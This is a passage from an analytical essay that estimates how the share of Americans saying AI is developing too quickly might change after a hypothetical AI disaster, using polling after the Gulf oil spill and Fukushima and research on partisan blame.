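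When the cause of a disaster is disputed, people can more easily believe what suits them. If some experts blamed a financial crash on AI trading systems and others blamed ordinary panic, support for slowing AI would probably rise among people who were already worried and stay flat among the rest. Distrust of companies might still harden in both groups if people suspected a cover-up. After Fukushima, Ipsos found that only 28% of people in Japan thought Japanese officials and institutions had communicated honestly, compared with 54% across all 24 countries surveyed. An AI company would struggle to avoid the same suspicion if it held the only records of what its system did.

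### Who governs and who gets the blame

Pew Research Center's *Post Spill, Still Drill?* (2010) reports that in the three months around the oil spill, support for more offshore drilling fell by 13 points among both Democrats and independents but went from 74% to 76% among Republicans. Obama had called for more drilling before the spill and extended a moratorium after it, so Democrats moved in the same direction as their party's president.

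The person in the White House after an AI disaster could likewise affect which party moves. These are plausible reactions in four cases:

| | People blame an American AI company | People blame a foreign attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Republican president who opposes slowing AI | Democrats demand a slowdown and blame the president too. Republicans divide between the worried and the loyal. | Republicans rally behind the president. More people in both parties want to stay ahead of rivals. |
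| Democratic president who orders a pause | Democrats support the pause. Republicans want action against the company but call the pause excessive. | Republicans accuse the president of weakness and say a pause helps the enemy. |

Even a clear outside enemy doesn't prevent partisan blame. Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2014), in *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution*, found that party loyalty biased which government appointees Americans blamed for the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

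Information about who was responsible for what can reduce partisan bias in blame. In *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, Malhotra (2008) told some people the job titles of the officials involved in the response to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Democrats and Republicans who were given the titles shifted their blame in the same direction. Such information might be harder to provide after an AI disaster, because few people could name an official whose job was to prevent it, and people would then be more likely to guess along party lines.

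### A projection from 64%

In September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly. Past disasters give a rough range for what that share might be after an AI disaster.

In some countries, surveys found little or no change in support for nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear power both just before the accident and a year later. American opinion could have shifted and returned between those two polls, but Latré and colleagues found practically no change in Spain even in the first weeks.

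The largest comparable shift is the 19-point fall in support for more offshore drilling after the Gulf oil spill, from 63% in February 2010 to 44% in June, according to Pew Research Center's *Offshore Drilling Support One Year after Gulf Oil Spill* (2011). Support for nuclear power fell equally far in Iraq after Fukushima, but the spill is a better match for a disaster in the United States. The poll questions are also alike, since people who oppose *more* drilling or say AI is moving *too fast* may still accept the technology itself.

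Most of the 19-point shift soon faded. Support for drilling was back up to 57% by March 2011, and Los Angeles Times' *Poll* (2012) reports that it reached 65% in March 2012. If opinion on AI followed the same course, these would be the shares saying "too fast":

| | At the peak (%) | After about 1 year (%) | After about 2 years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Same shift as drilling, in points | 83 | 70 | 62 |
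| Same shift as drilling, in odds | 79 | 70 | 62 |

The last row allows for the difficulty of winning over the remaining sceptics. The odds of supporting more drilling fell from 1.70 (63 ÷ 37) to 0.79 (44 ÷ 56), a factor of about 2.17. The odds of saying "too fast" are now 1.78 (64 ÷ 36). If they rose by the same factor, they would reach 3.85, meaning 79% would say "too fast".

Other measurements fall inside this range. Grist (2010) lists six national polls in which support for drilling had fallen by 9 to 17 points by May 2010. Falls of that size would put the AI figure between 73% and 81%, so the choice of poll can change the estimate by 8 points even for a single disaster. The average fall of 4.5 points after Fukushima would put it at 68 or 69%. Latré and colleagues think they are more likely to have overestimated that fall than underestimated it, because people had to recall their earlier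 views after the interviewer had reminded them of the accident.

If every Democrat said "too fast" and Republicans stayed at 54%, the average of the two parties would be 77%. To reach 83%, the top of the range, at least 66% of Republicans would have to agree, and Republicans' views didn't change at all in the first weeks after the oil spill. For a serious disaster at home, the best guess therefore seems to be a peak in the 70s and a figure between 64% and 70% a year later.

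This prediction could still be wrong in either direction. Latré and colleagues left out Japan because it had experienced the accident directly, so their results don't show how far opinion moves in the country that suffers most. The shift in opinion might also fade more slowly after an AI disaster. Petrol prices had risen by 17% in the roughly ten weeks before the 2012 drilling poll, which gave Americans a reason to want more oil, and there is no close equivalent for AI.

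This projection doesn't extend to a ban. During the oil spill, Gallup found that 46% of Americans opposed increased offshore drilling, but only 19% opposed all offshore drilling. A Bloomberg poll that summer found that 73% considered a ban on deepwater drilling unnecessary and called the spill a "freak accident". Mother Jones' *Bloomberg’s Bad Oil Drilling Poll* (2010) criticized Bloomberg's account of the result, pointing out that Obama had ordered only a five-month moratorium during a safety review. Even allowing for bad wording, neither poll shows a majority for ending offshore drilling.

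Fukushima provides the best evidence on the other side. In the Ipsos survey, 69% of those who knew about the accident agreed that the world should stop all plans to build nuclear plants. But the only other answer offered was that the accident was isolated and nothing should stop the industry, so people who wanted safer plants had no answer that matched their view. Of the 62% who opposed nuclear power in the same survey, about four in ten were open to modernising electricity production with existing or new plants, which left firm opponents at only about 38% of all respondents. Support for nuclear power also recovered from 38% to 45% by the next Ipsos poll, according to NS Energy.

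The 19 points from the drilling polls cannot meaningfully be added to the 30% of Americans who would rule out superhuman AI forever. The people who switched to "too fast" after a disaster would previously have been comfortable with the pace of AI, and they are among the least likely to want it banned.
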